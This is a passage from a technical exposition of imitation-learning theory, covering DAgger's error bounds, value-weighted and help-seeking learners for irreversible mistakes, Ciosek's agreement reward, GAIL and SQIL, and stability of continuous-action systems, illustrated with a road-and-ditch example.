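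On Road and Ditch, the costliest mistake is a swerve at the first step. The demonstrator is still in Ditch after k attempts to get out with probability (1 − q)^k. Adding up over the remaining T − 1 steps gives

u = (1 − (1 − q)^(T−1))/q,

which is about 1/q for short recoveries and can never exceed T − 1.

| q (success of steering back) | u for 100 steps | u for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
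| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 94 | 632 |
| 0 | 99 | 999 |

For the learner that never steers back, with q = 1 and T = 100, δ_L is 0.049. The bound is 4.9 and the true loss is 4.8.

### From no regret to few disagreements

The theorem is useful only for a learner that already has a small δ_L. DAgger has to find such a learner even though each round of training changes the states over which δ_L is measured.

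Ross and colleagues take the answer from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a policy in each round and receives that round's loss function only afterwards. Its *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent chooses the loss functions.

Here the loss function for round i measures a policy's disagreement with the demonstrator on the states that the i-th policy visits, so the i-th policy's loss is its disagreement on its own states. After N rounds, the average of these losses is at most e_N + γ_N, where e_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight and γ_N is the regret. At least one of the N policies has a loss no higher than this average, which completes the argument if the learner is in control throughout.

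Retraining on all data so far is a no-regret algorithm known as "follow the leader". It requires a strongly convex loss, so in practice the learner minimizes a smooth function that is never smaller than the disagreement. The regret then shrinks roughly as 1/N, and after about uT rounds it adds only a constant to the lost reward. If each round has only a few episodes, the guarantee requires on the order of u²T² rounds. Even with u = 1 and T = 100 steps, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds, compared with the 20 that Ross and colleagues ran.

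More rounds do not reduce e_N. It is zero if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Otherwise it depends on which states the rejected policies happened to visit, and those states can lead training to choose the worse policy. Suppose q = ½ and there are two candidates. Candidate A swerves on half of its Road steps but always steers back. Candidate B never swerves but would sit still in Ditch. If training starts by running A, half of the labelled states are in Ditch. A disagrees with the demonstrator on a quarter of the labels and B on half of them, so retraining keeps A every round. The regret is zero because A agrees with the demonstrator more often than B on these states, even though A loses half the reward and B would never have left Road.

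In this example, starting with the demonstrator's recordings avoids the problem. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that the problem affects a broad family of DAgger-style objectives. In their two-step task with two candidate policies, a learner that starts from a randomly chosen one has a fixed chance of keeping the bad one throughout training. Their remedy gives a visited state less weight in judging a candidate that would rarely have reached it. The weight is the candidate's probability of reaching the state divided by the probability under the policy that was running, capped at 1. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. For candidate B, Ditch would get a weight of zero.

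Li and Zhang (2023), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, also consider demonstrators outside the policy class. They give an algorithm with guarantees for any policy class if the learner can draw samples from an "explorative" distribution over states. Their practical version, Bootstrap-DAgger, doesn't need those samples. Both versions beat online and offline baselines in simulated control tasks.

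### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and the learner was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, the learner fell off the track about twice per lap even after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

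In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the learner had four linear classifiers, one for each button. The score was the distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so a learner trained by cloning had no example of how to get free when Mario ended up right against one, and he often stayed stuck. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner took full control after the first round. It reached 3,030 when the demonstrator's share of control halved each round, possibly because the demonstrator could free a stuck Mario before he filled the data with copies of the same scene. Both scores are about 70% of the full distance. The remaining gap may well be e_N, since linear classifiers given only the screen can hardly reproduce a planner that uses the game's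 internal state.

The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous prediction as an input. The data contained about 6,600 words. Classifying each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised it to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The learner's predictions affect only a small part of its next input, so errors can compound less than in the games.

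Labelling takes a lot of work in such experiments. A person has to supply about 20,000 joystick positions for twenty laps. Twenty rounds of Mario produced 100,000 labels, which was feasible because the demonstrator was a program.

### Disagreements that matter and disagreements that don't

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, however much they lower the learner's value. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road along a cliff. A learner that drives straight over the edge is easy to train, because after that the demonstrator would also go straight. In an episode of 100 steps it disagrees once, so δ_L is 0.01. The theorem still holds, because u is about 100, but training that only counts disagreements can produce such a policy.

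Their method, AggreVaTe, instead measures how serious each mistake is. It interrupts the learner at a random step, tries an action, and lets the demonstrator finish the episode. The total cost from that point on becomes the action's label, and the learner trains to choose actions with low cost. The factor u disappears from the guarantee because the labels already account for it. The lost reward is at most T times the average excess cost of the learner's choices, plus terms that vanish with more rounds.

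AggreVaTe scores each action as if the demonstrator will take over afterwards, which can be too optimistic. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe road. The demonstrator can drive the short road, but no policy in the learner's class can, though some can drive the longer one. The scores favour the short road, so AggreVaTe sends the learner there, and the learner eventually falls off.

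Foster and colleagues proved that such labels can save an unlimited number of episodes, for learners that must return a policy from the given class. Their construction resembles their two-step task with a complicated random choice, except that here the value of each action is simple. A learner that receives values for the states it visits needs only a few episodes, while a learner that receives only action labels, or one that has recordings annotated with values, needs many. For action labels alone, their guarantee for DAgger with N episodes is of order uT·log|Π|/N. With shared parameters, cloning achieves T·log|Π|/N, so DAgger's bound is better only when one mistake reduces the total reward by less than a single step's reward.

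That comparison assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, drop this assumption and find a larger benefit. They instead require the learner's class of candidate value functions to contain Q_D, the demonstrator's expected total reward for each state and action. This can be a much weaker requirement, since a demonstrator may choose between equally good actions by a rule that is hard to represent but doesn't affect value.

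The OVI algorithm uses only the demonstrator's actions, never rewards or values. By the performance-difference lemma, the learner loses little if its choices in the states it visits are nearly as good as the demonstrator's according to Q_D. The learner doesn't know which candidate Q-function is Q_D, so OVI looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator's choices under *every* candidate. Like forward training, it works through the episode one step at a time, so the distribution of states at each step is fixed before it chooses the policy for that step.

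Recordings can't replace the interaction. Viano and colleagues prove that if we know only that the class contains Q_D, any offline method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy class. A learner can match the demonstrator's value while visiting different states, and the recordings don't cover those states.

OVI's guarantee requires many queries. If each of T steps can earn a reward of 1 and the learner may lose a fraction f of the total, the number of queries is of order T⁵/f⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For T = 10 and f = 0.1, that is on the order of a billion. OVI needed far fewer in simulated control tasks. With ten rounds of queries and a demonstrator network 64 units wide, it outperformed cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the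 demonstrator's.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When a kart falls off the track, the game puts it back in the middle. If nothing gets the learner out of the ditch, q is 0, u is T − 1, and the guarantee grows with T², as it does for cloning. The demonstrator can still label Ditch states, but the label "steer back" doesn't help there. DAgger also has to let the learner fall into the ditch before the demonstrator can label those states, which is acceptable in a game but not with a real car.

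No learner can manage such tasks by itself. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Whichever action the learner picks may be the bad one, and it can't undo the choice, so it needs to ask the demonstrator *before* acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the learner also needs a way to decide when to ask.

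Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, decide by comparing models of the demonstrator. The learner starts with a countable list of possible demonstrator policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at least as high.
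2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and hands control to the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose two models remain on Road. One always goes straight, and the other goes straight with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it, so it goes straight with probability 0.9, never swerves, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. It can swerve only if every remaining model gives swerving a positive probability.

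As long as the true model is among those kept, the learner never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If w is the prior weight of the true model, it stays among them for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The environment may depend on the entire history and never reset, and the demonstrator may choose at random. Questions become rare, since the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up, on average, to at most

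|A| · (24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. This is finite but enormous. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the learner to ask for longer than any real task lasts.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner. With the same numbers and 100 steps, however, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−3,600,000). The bound is zero for events that are impossible under the demonstrator, which is the case that matters on Road.

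The method did much better than its bounds in a toy problem. The learner acted as a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom would leave for good if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes. It considered about half a million models, including the true one, as the theory requires. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of its recommendations. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the true model is included is often unrealistic, and that α has to be well below w, which is usually unknown.

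Plaut and colleagues' learner uses the distance between states to decide when to ask the demonstrator what to do. States are points in n-dimensional space, and the paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that using the demonstrator's action from a nearby state, instead of its action for the current state, changes the distribution of the next state by at most L times the distance between the two states, with the change measured in TV. At each step, a base learner proposes an action. The learner takes it if the demonstrator took the same action in some stored state within a threshold distance. Otherwise it asks, does what the demonstrator would do, and stores the answer. It also asks at random now and then to train the base learner.

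On a road beside an inescapable ditch, such a learner never swerves. Whenever the base learner proposes to swerve, no stored state on Road is labeled with that action, so the learner asks the demonstrator and goes straight.

With irreversible mistakes, a low *average* error rate is no protection, because one mistake can cost the reward of all T steps. The total harm from mistakes has to shrink as T grows. Plaut and colleagues achieve this by making the threshold smaller for longer tasks. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+2)), but each happens close to a state where the action was right, and the harm it can do shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total harm therefore shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T for the reward at stake gives a loss of order

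T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions is of the same order, so both the loss per step and the rate of asking go to zero. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for processes with infinitely many states, some of which the learner cannot come back from. The guarantee requires that the policy class contain the demonstrator's policy and be limited in complexity, and that the learner judge distances between states perfectly.

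The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks on about 3% of steps if n = 1 and on 53% if n = 10. With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² steps to bring the rate down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of initial recordings could improve this considerably, because the learner would no longer have to cover the entire space with questions.

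## Rewarding the learner for agreeing with the demonstrator

DAgger reduces disagreement on the learner's own states by having the demonstrator label them. Ciosek's method instead uses only recordings of the demonstrator and an environment in which the learner can practise. At each step, the learner earns a reward of 1 if the recordings contain its current state together with the action it takes, and 0 otherwise. Any reinforcement-learning method can then search for the policy with the highest average of this reward, without using the task's true reward.

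If the demonstrator is deterministic, each recorded state-action pair shows the action it always takes in that state. A learner whose long-run average reward is 1 − κ per step therefore takes the demonstrator's action on at least a fraction 1 − κ of its own steps, so δ_L ≤ κ.

On Road and Ditch with q = 1, suppose that motor noise makes the learner swerve on 1% of its Road steps, whatever action it chooses. The recordings contain only going straight on Road, so the learner earns no reward in Ditch, whatever it does there. Steering back still increases its total reward, because it can earn again once it is on Road. A learner that always steers back earns 0.98 per step, one that steers back on 1% of its Ditch steps earns 0.495, and one that never steers back earns nothing in the long run. All three score the same on fresh recordings, so behaviour cloning does not favour the first. Reinforcement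 learning finds the recovery by trial and error, without any recorded example. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the same advantage for a learner that knows the transition probabilities. Such a learner can correct its course after a wrong action, so errors need not compound.

The reward a learner earns can understate how often it agrees with the demonstrator. The learner that always steers back has κ = 0.0198, although it disagrees with the demonstrator on only 0.0099 of its steps. The demonstrator would steer back too, but no recording contains that state-action pair.

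### From earned reward to value

Ciosek proves that a learner with earned reward 1 − κ has a value per step within

κ(1 + 4·t_mix)

of the demonstrator's, for every true reward between 0 and 1. Here t_mix is the demonstrator's mixing time. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic and that both chains can get from any state to any other without cycling.

The proof splits the learner's path into runs of agreement with the demonstrator. Within a run, the states follow the demonstrator's chain from the run's first state. Starting from that state instead of the stationary distribution lowers the run's expected total reward by at most 2·t_mix, whatever that state is. Ciosek's conversion from TV to reward contains an unnecessary factor of 2, so Lemma 6 gives a bound of 4·t_mix per run. For a run of ℓ steps, the loss per step is then at most 4·t_mix/ℓ, which is small if the run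 is long.

A path with B disagreements has at most B + 1 runs of agreement (Lemma 7), so the average number of runs per step is at most κ in the limit of long paths. Each run can reduce the total reward by up to 4·t_mix. The steps with a disagreement may earn no reward, which reduces the average reward per step by at most another κ.

One step of this proof fails as written. Ciosek groups the runs by length and applies Lemma 6 to each group, which wrongly assumes that runs lasting exactly 50 steps, for example, must look like the first 50 steps of the demonstrator's chain. If the learner goes wrong in only one state, a run that lasts 50 steps avoided that state for 50 steps, and the states it passed through may have been unusually poor.

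The result survives if one looks at where each run starts and ends instead of how long it lasts. Let h(s) be the total extra reward that the demonstrator would collect by starting in state s rather than from its stationary distribution. On every step of agreement, the expected reward plus the expected change in h equals the demonstrator's long-run average. Over a whole run, the learner's expected shortfall is therefore h at the end minus h at the start, whatever made the run end. Two starting states can differ in h by at most g(0) + g(1) + g(2) + …, the sum behind the mixing-time bound. It never exceeds 2·t_mix, so each run costs at most that much and the bound improves to

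κ(1 + 2·t_mix).

The second exact formula for the long-run distribution gives the same constant directly, since it bounds the gap in value by (1 + 2·t_mix)·δ_L, and δ_L ≤ κ. This derivation also assumes nothing about the learner's chain, which is useful because a reinforcement-learning method may return a policy whose chain cycles or never revisits some states. The demonstrator's chain can have transient states, so the result covers Road and Ditch. In that example, t_mix is 1, and the bound on the loss of the learner that always steers back is 0.059, while its true loss is 0.0099.

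Unlike δ_L, κ is measurable without the demonstrator. One can run the learner, look up each state-action pair in the recordings, and count the pairs that don't appear there. The bound applies to any policy, so one can also use it to test a cloned policy. For example, with κ = 0.001 and t_mix = 10, the policy loses at most 0.021 per step under any reward between 0 and 1. The mixing time is harder to obtain because it is a property of the demonstrator, and one usually has to estimate it or argue for an upper limit.

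### How many recorded steps it takes

To determine whether the learner can reach a small κ, Ciosek considers how much reward the demonstrator itself would earn. The demonstrator would miss the reward only in states that the recordings don't contain. A learner that maximises the reward must earn at least as much as the demonstrator would, and a method that stops short of the maximum adds its shortfall to κ.

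Lemma 4 compares the demonstrator's stationary distribution with the histogram of N consecutive recorded steps. For any c > 0, the TV distance between them is at most

c + √(8|S|·t_mix/N)

with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−c²N/(4.5·t_mix)). Lemma 5 applies this to one event, the set of pairs that never occur in the recordings. The histogram gives this event probability 0, so the demonstrator's probability of it can't exceed the TV distance. That is also a limit on κ.

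Combining this with the bound on value gives Proposition 1. With probability at least 1 − p, the learner's state-action distribution is within TV η of the demonstrator's, and its value per step within η, if

N ≥ max{800|S|, 450·log(2/p)} · t_mix³/η².

Two of the three factors of t_mix come from the value bound. Keeping κ(1 + 4·t_mix) below η requires κ to be of order η/t_mix, and a histogram's error shrinks only as 1/√N, so N must grow as t_mix². The third factor arises because consecutive states in a slowly mixing chain carry overlapping information.

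For 100 states, a mixing time of 10, η = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the requirement is 80,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 8 billion steps. At ten steps a second, the demonstrator would need about 25 years to record them.

The size of this number comes more from the proof than from the problem, so it is a poor guide for planning data collection. Rounding 1 + 4·t_mix up to 5·t_mix accounts for some of it, and using the exact value 1 + 2·t_mix = 21 instead reduces the requirement to 1.4 billion. Proposition 1 is still useful because it shows that a finite amount of data suffices, that this amount doesn't depend on how long the learner will run, and that imitation needs more data when mixing is slow.

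Most of the rest comes from comparing whole histograms. The demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, so the learner needs to have seen each common state only once and doesn't need to know how common it is. From any starting state, the demonstrator takes at most 2·t_mix/d_D(s) steps on average to reach s. (The average time multiplied by d_D(s) is a difference between two entries of the fundamental matrix, and this difference is at most g(0) + g(1) + g(2) + ….) The probability that the recordings miss s therefore falls exponentially with N. Adding up over all states shows that the missed states account, on average, for at most a share 4|S|·t_mix/N of the demonstrator's steps. In the same example, 840,000 steps keep the average loss below 0.1 per step, and 17 million keep the loss below that level with probability 95%.

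The loss in this version shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N, as it does for cloning a deterministic demonstrator.

### Why a random demonstrator breaks the reward

When the demonstrator's policy is random, a recorded state-action pair shows only that the demonstrator sometimes takes that action in that state. Suppose the demonstrator swerves on one Road step in a thousand and, once in Ditch, sits still half the time and steers back half the time, with q = 1. It then spends 0.2% of its time in Ditch. A long enough recording contains all four state-action pairs, so every policy earns a reward of 1 at every step. Even a learner that sits in Ditch forever earns full reward, although its value is 0 and the demonstrator's is 0.998.

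Ciosek points out that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, which a reinforcement-learning method may return. A deterministic policy can't reproduce the state-action distribution of a demonstrator that randomises its actions, so no single fixed reward can guarantee imitation of such a demonstrator.

The bound with δ_L still holds. In Ditch the stationary learner differs from the demonstrator by a TV of ½, so δ_L is ½. For this demonstrator the sum g(0) + g(1) + g(2) + … is 1/0.501, and multiplying it by δ_L gives 0.998, which is exactly the shift. But measuring δ_L now requires the demonstrator's action probabilities in the states the learner visits, which a list of recorded pairs doesn't provide.

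### Adversarial imitation

One way round the problem is to let the reward change during training. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks against each other:

1. A *discriminator* learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's.
2. The learner gets more reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator, and improves its policy by reinforcement learning.
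3. The learner now produces different pairs, so the discriminator trains again, and the cycle repeats.

For a given learner, the best discriminator assigns each pair the probability ρ_L/(ρ_L + ρ_D) of having come from the learner. Against this discriminator, the learner is minimising the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS) between the two state-action distributions, up to a constant:

JS = ½KL(ρ_L‖ρ̄) + ½KL(ρ_D‖ρ̄), with ρ̄ = (ρ_L + ρ_D)/2.

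Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is symmetric and never exceeds log 2. It is at most the total variation distance (TV), and TV is at most √(2·JS), so if one is close to zero, the other is too. When Ciosek's learner matches a deterministic demonstrator in TV, it therefore also does well on GAIL's objective, without training a discriminator.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared GAIL with cloning in a discounted process. Let k be the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's action choices over the demonstrator's states. For rewards between −R and R, the loss in total discounted reward is at most

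2√2·R·√k/(1 − γ)² for cloning, and 2√2·R·√JS/(1 − γ) for GAIL.

The second bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). This doesn't prove that GAIL compounds errors less, because k and JS measure different things. JS compares the distributions of states and actions, so it already includes any shift the learner's errors have caused. Xu and colleagues also say that the result doesn't make GAIL better overall.

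At γ = 0.99, the learner that swerves with probability 0.01 and never steers back has a true loss of 49.75 out of a possible 100. Its k is 0.010, but its JS is 0.217 because it spends half of its discounted time in Ditch. Subtracting ½ from rewards that range from 0 to 1 gives R = ½. The cloning bound on this loss is then about 1,400, while the GAIL bound is 66.

Even the cloning bound's second factor of 1/(1 − γ) is partly an artefact of measuring disagreement by √k. Xu and colleagues argue that the quadratic growth is unavoidable, using a process in which a single decision leads to a reward of either +1 or −1 for ever. The demonstrator makes the good choice with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. The loss is γ/(10(1 − γ)), and k is about 0.011(1 − γ), since the decision takes up only one step. As γ approaches 1, √k shrinks, so the bound grows like 1/(1 − γ)^1.5 while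 the loss grows like 1/(1 − γ). The example shows that the quadratic factor is unavoidable when disagreement is measured by TV, but it doesn't show this for √k.

A better bound follows from looking at whole runs of a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. KL divergence adds up over steps, and a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so the KL divergence between the demonstrator's runs and the learner's is k/(1 − γ). The last state-action pair of a run has distribution ρ_D or ρ_L, and looking at only one part of a run can't increase the divergence. Pinsker's inequality then gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

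J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ √(k/2)/(1 − γ)^1.5.

For the learner that never steers back, this is 71, close to the 66 from JS. GAIL's main advantage is that it trains directly to reduce the mismatch in visited states, whereas cloning can reduce only k, with no direct control over the shift that results.

### What matching distributions costs

Finite data changes the comparison again. From m independent recorded pairs, with a deterministic demonstrator and realizability, Xu and colleagues bound the loss of cloning by

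2R·log(|Π|/p)/((1 − γ)²m)

with probability at least 1 − p. GAIL's statistical error has a single factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it shrinks only like 1/√m, since GAIL has to estimate a distribution. If every constant and logarithm were 1, the bounds at γ = 0.99 would be 10,000/m and 100/√m. GAIL would have the lower bound below 10,000 pairs, and cloning above.

GAIL's bound also depends on the set of functions the discriminator can represent. With too rich a set, the discriminator can pick up accidental features of a small sample, and with too limited a set, it can miss real differences. For example, a discriminator that can only output constants can't distinguish any learner from the demonstrator. Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of discriminator functions, and it gets weaker as the weights grow. In their experiments, a moderate penalty on how sharply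 the discriminator's output changes worked better than no penalty or a strong one. Reducing the number of layers should also help according to the theory, but it made no significant difference.

They tested the effect of the horizon on three simulated locomotion tasks, using three demonstrations and three random seeds for each. As γ rose, cloning's performance relative to the demonstrator fell behind GAIL's. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive with GAIL. Both results are what the finite-data bounds suggest, though three seeds is a small sample.

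Practice in the environment can also make up for missing demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* describes a method for deterministic demonstrators that first trains a clone on half of the recordings and runs it in the environment. As long as a practice episode stays in states that this half covers, the clone acts exactly as the demonstrator would, so these episodes show where the demonstrator goes without further demonstrations. The method uses the other half of the recordings to estimate the rest of the demonstrator's state-action distribution. The learner builds a model of the environment from further practice and chooses the policy whose state-action distribution in this model is closest to the estimate. The lost reward is at most twice the error of the estimate, plus twice the error of the model, plus any error in the final optimisation.

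According to the comparison in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), such a method can reduce the loss to order |S|T^1.5/N, ignoring logarithms. Rajaraman and colleagues' earlier method had to know the transition probabilities to reach this rate. An older adversarial method by Shani and colleagues has a loss of order √(|S|T²/N). With 20 states, 100 steps and 20,000 demonstrations, the two expressions are 1 and about 3.2, and the total reward can be as high as 100. However, to reduce the loss to 1 with two actions, the newer method needs on the order of 800 million practice episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

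The power of 1.5 cannot be improved in general. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that with three or more states, some processes force a loss of order T^1.5/N even on a learner that knows the transition probabilities. An optimal demonstrator is easier to copy when these probabilities are known, but not when they are unknown. In the known case, with three states and a reward only at the last step, the loss can be of order 1/N, regardless of the horizon, if the demonstrator is optimal. Without optimality, no method can guarantee even order √T/N with high probability.

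### Two heuristics and a test on simulated robots

Ruohan Wang and colleagues proposed the agreement reward in 2019, before its theory was developed, under the name *random expert distillation*. For finite processes their algorithm is the same as Ciosek's, but they gave no guarantee for the resulting policy. They concentrated on large problems, where a learner almost never meets a recorded state exactly, so a program has to estimate whether the demonstrator might have produced a given state-action pair.

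SQIL, which Reddy, Dragan and Levine published in 2020, avoids this estimate. The learner trains on a mixture of recorded pairs, which all get a reward of 1, and its own pairs, which all get 0. If the two halves are equally large, a pair's average reward is

ρ_D/(ρ_D + ρ_L).

This is the probability that GAIL's best discriminator would assign to the pair having come from the demonstrator. SQIL therefore gets a reward similar to GAIL's without training a discriminator, at least while the learner's stored pairs reflect its current policy. The reward changes as the learner improves, and is ½ everywhere once the two distributions match. Ciosek's guarantee depends on a fixed reward, so it doesn't apply to SQIL, which he notes has no guarantee of its own.

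For his experiments, Ciosek replaced the exact match with a distance. The learner's reward is 1 minus the squared distance from its state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair. The proofs don't apply to this version. He tested it on four simulated robots (a hopper, an ant, a walker and a half-cheetah), with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning for 2 million steps. The amount of recorded data ranged from a fraction of an episode to 16 episodes. He compared it with cloning, GAIL, SQIL and GMMIL, another adversarial method. Every method except cloning interacted with the simulator for 500,000 steps, used the same underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ran with five random seeds.

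With 16 episodes, every method except cloning worked well. GMMIL needed more data than the others on the hopper and the walker, while the agreement reward reached top performance with less data than the others on the ant. The agreement reward also needed fewer practice steps on the ant and about as many on the other three robots. Proposition 1 would require far more than 16 episodes, but it covers only finite state spaces, so it doesn't apply to these robots.

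The clearest practical difference was in computing time. On the hopper with 16 episodes:

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 17 seconds |
| SQIL | 95 minutes |
| Agreement reward | 99 minutes |
| GAIL | 214 minutes |
| GMMIL | 449 minutes |

Ciosek attributes GAIL's extra time to the discriminator. SQIL and the agreement reward spend most of their time simulating the robot, which cloning doesn't need to do.

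He also checked whether earned reward still predicts true reward when the match is only approximate. During the first 50,000 steps of training on the hopper, he ran each intermediate policy 100 times and compared its average earned reward with its average true reward. The relationship was nearly linear. This suggests that earned reward could help judge a learner when the true reward is unknown, but the evidence comes from a single robot early in training, when most changes to the policy improve both rewards.

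## Robots and other systems with continuous actions

For his experiments on simulated robots, Ciosek replaced the exact match between actions with a distance. The theory needs the same change. A steering angle can take any value in a range. If the demonstrator steers 2.00 degrees to the left and the learner steers 2.01, the TV distance between the two deterministic policies in that state is 1 because the actions differ, and it would be no larger if the learner had steered off the road. For a learner that is always slightly off, δ_D and δ_L both equal 1, and every bound that multiplies them by an amplification factor is useless.

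Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider policies that depend on a single number between 0 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. From n exact recordings, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n. In the worst case, though, its prediction is slightly wrong in almost every state, so the expected TV stays at 1 however many recordings it has. The horizon-free bounds for cloning also fail, because they need a learner that usually reproduces a whole episode exactly. A linear policy is an exception, because a finite number of recordings determines it completely. Rounding actions to a grid also makes TV usable, but the rounding error can then grow over the episode like any other error.

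When actions are continuous, disagreement between the learner and the demonstrator has to be measured as the distance between their actions, |π_L(x) − π_D(x)| in state x. A small distance limits the loss of value only if the reward changes gradually with the state and the action. This excludes, for example, a reward that drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the road. The loss also depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink as the system runs.

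### Systems that shrink deviations and systems that magnify them

Let e_t be the learner's deviation from the demonstrator's path after t steps, starting from zero. Suppose the learner adds a constant error δ at each step, and that its reactions and the car's dynamics together multiply the existing deviation by λ. Then

e_{t+1} = λe_t + δ, so e_t = δ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(t−1)).

| λ | Deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
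|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5δ | 10δ | 10δ |
| 1 | 10δ | 50δ | 100δ |
| 1.1 | 16δ | 1,160δ | 138,000δ |

If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.9 and adds at most δ of new error, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 10δ. With a factor of 1.1 instead, the first error alone grows more than a hundredfold after 50 steps.

The general version of "λ below 1" is *incremental stability*. Let the next state be f(x_t, u_t), where u_t is the action. The system is incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

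|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ Cρ^t |x_1 − x′_1| + Σ_{k≤t} Cρ^(t−k) |u_k − u′_k|.

The effect of a different starting state or action decays exponentially. If two trajectories start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than η, their states never differ by more than Cη/(1 − ρ), so 1/(1 − ρ) is analogous to the mixing time.

This definition describes the *open loop*, in which the actions do not depend on the state. A policy that chooses actions based on the state forms a *closed loop* with the system. The closed loop is stable if the same inequality holds when u_k is the perturbation added to the policy's action at step k.

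As in the exact formulas for state distributions, it matters which policy's closed loop propagates the error. The learner follows the path the demonstrator would follow if π_L(x) − π_D(x) were added to the demonstrator's action at each state x along that path. So if the demonstrator's closed loop is stable, the learner's path deviates from the demonstrator's by at most C/(1 − ρ) times the largest difference between their actions in the states the learner visits.

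Recordings show disagreement only on the demonstrator's states, and then the learner's loop has to be stable. In that case, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the lost value by

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the average disagreement on the demonstrator's states, where L limits how sharply the learner's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1 the factor is 30, whatever the length of the episode.

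### How a learner can fit every recording and still be unstable

Suppose a car's distance x from the centre of its lane follows x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, where u_t is the steering input. The demonstrator steers u = −0.2x, so each step multiplies x by 0.9. If the demonstrator always starts in the centre, it stays there, and every recording contains only x = 0 and u = 0. A learner that never steers fits these recordings perfectly, but each step then multiplies x by 1.1, so a deviation of one centimetre grows to more than a metre in 50 steps.

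That car drifts away when nobody steers. If the open loop is stable, never steering is at least safe, and one might expect imitation to be safe too. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it need not be, with a pair of two-dimensional systems. For one choice of their parameter, the next state is:

- in system A, x₁′ = 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ and x₂′ = −0.75x₁ + u₂;
- in system B, x₁′ = −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ and x₂′ = u₂.

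Both systems are stable if both actions are zero. Each system has its own demonstrator, which brings any state to zero in one step. All recordings start with x₁ = 0, where the two demonstrators act identically, with u₁ = −0.75x₂ and u₂ = 0. It is therefore impossible to tell from the recordings which system produced them.

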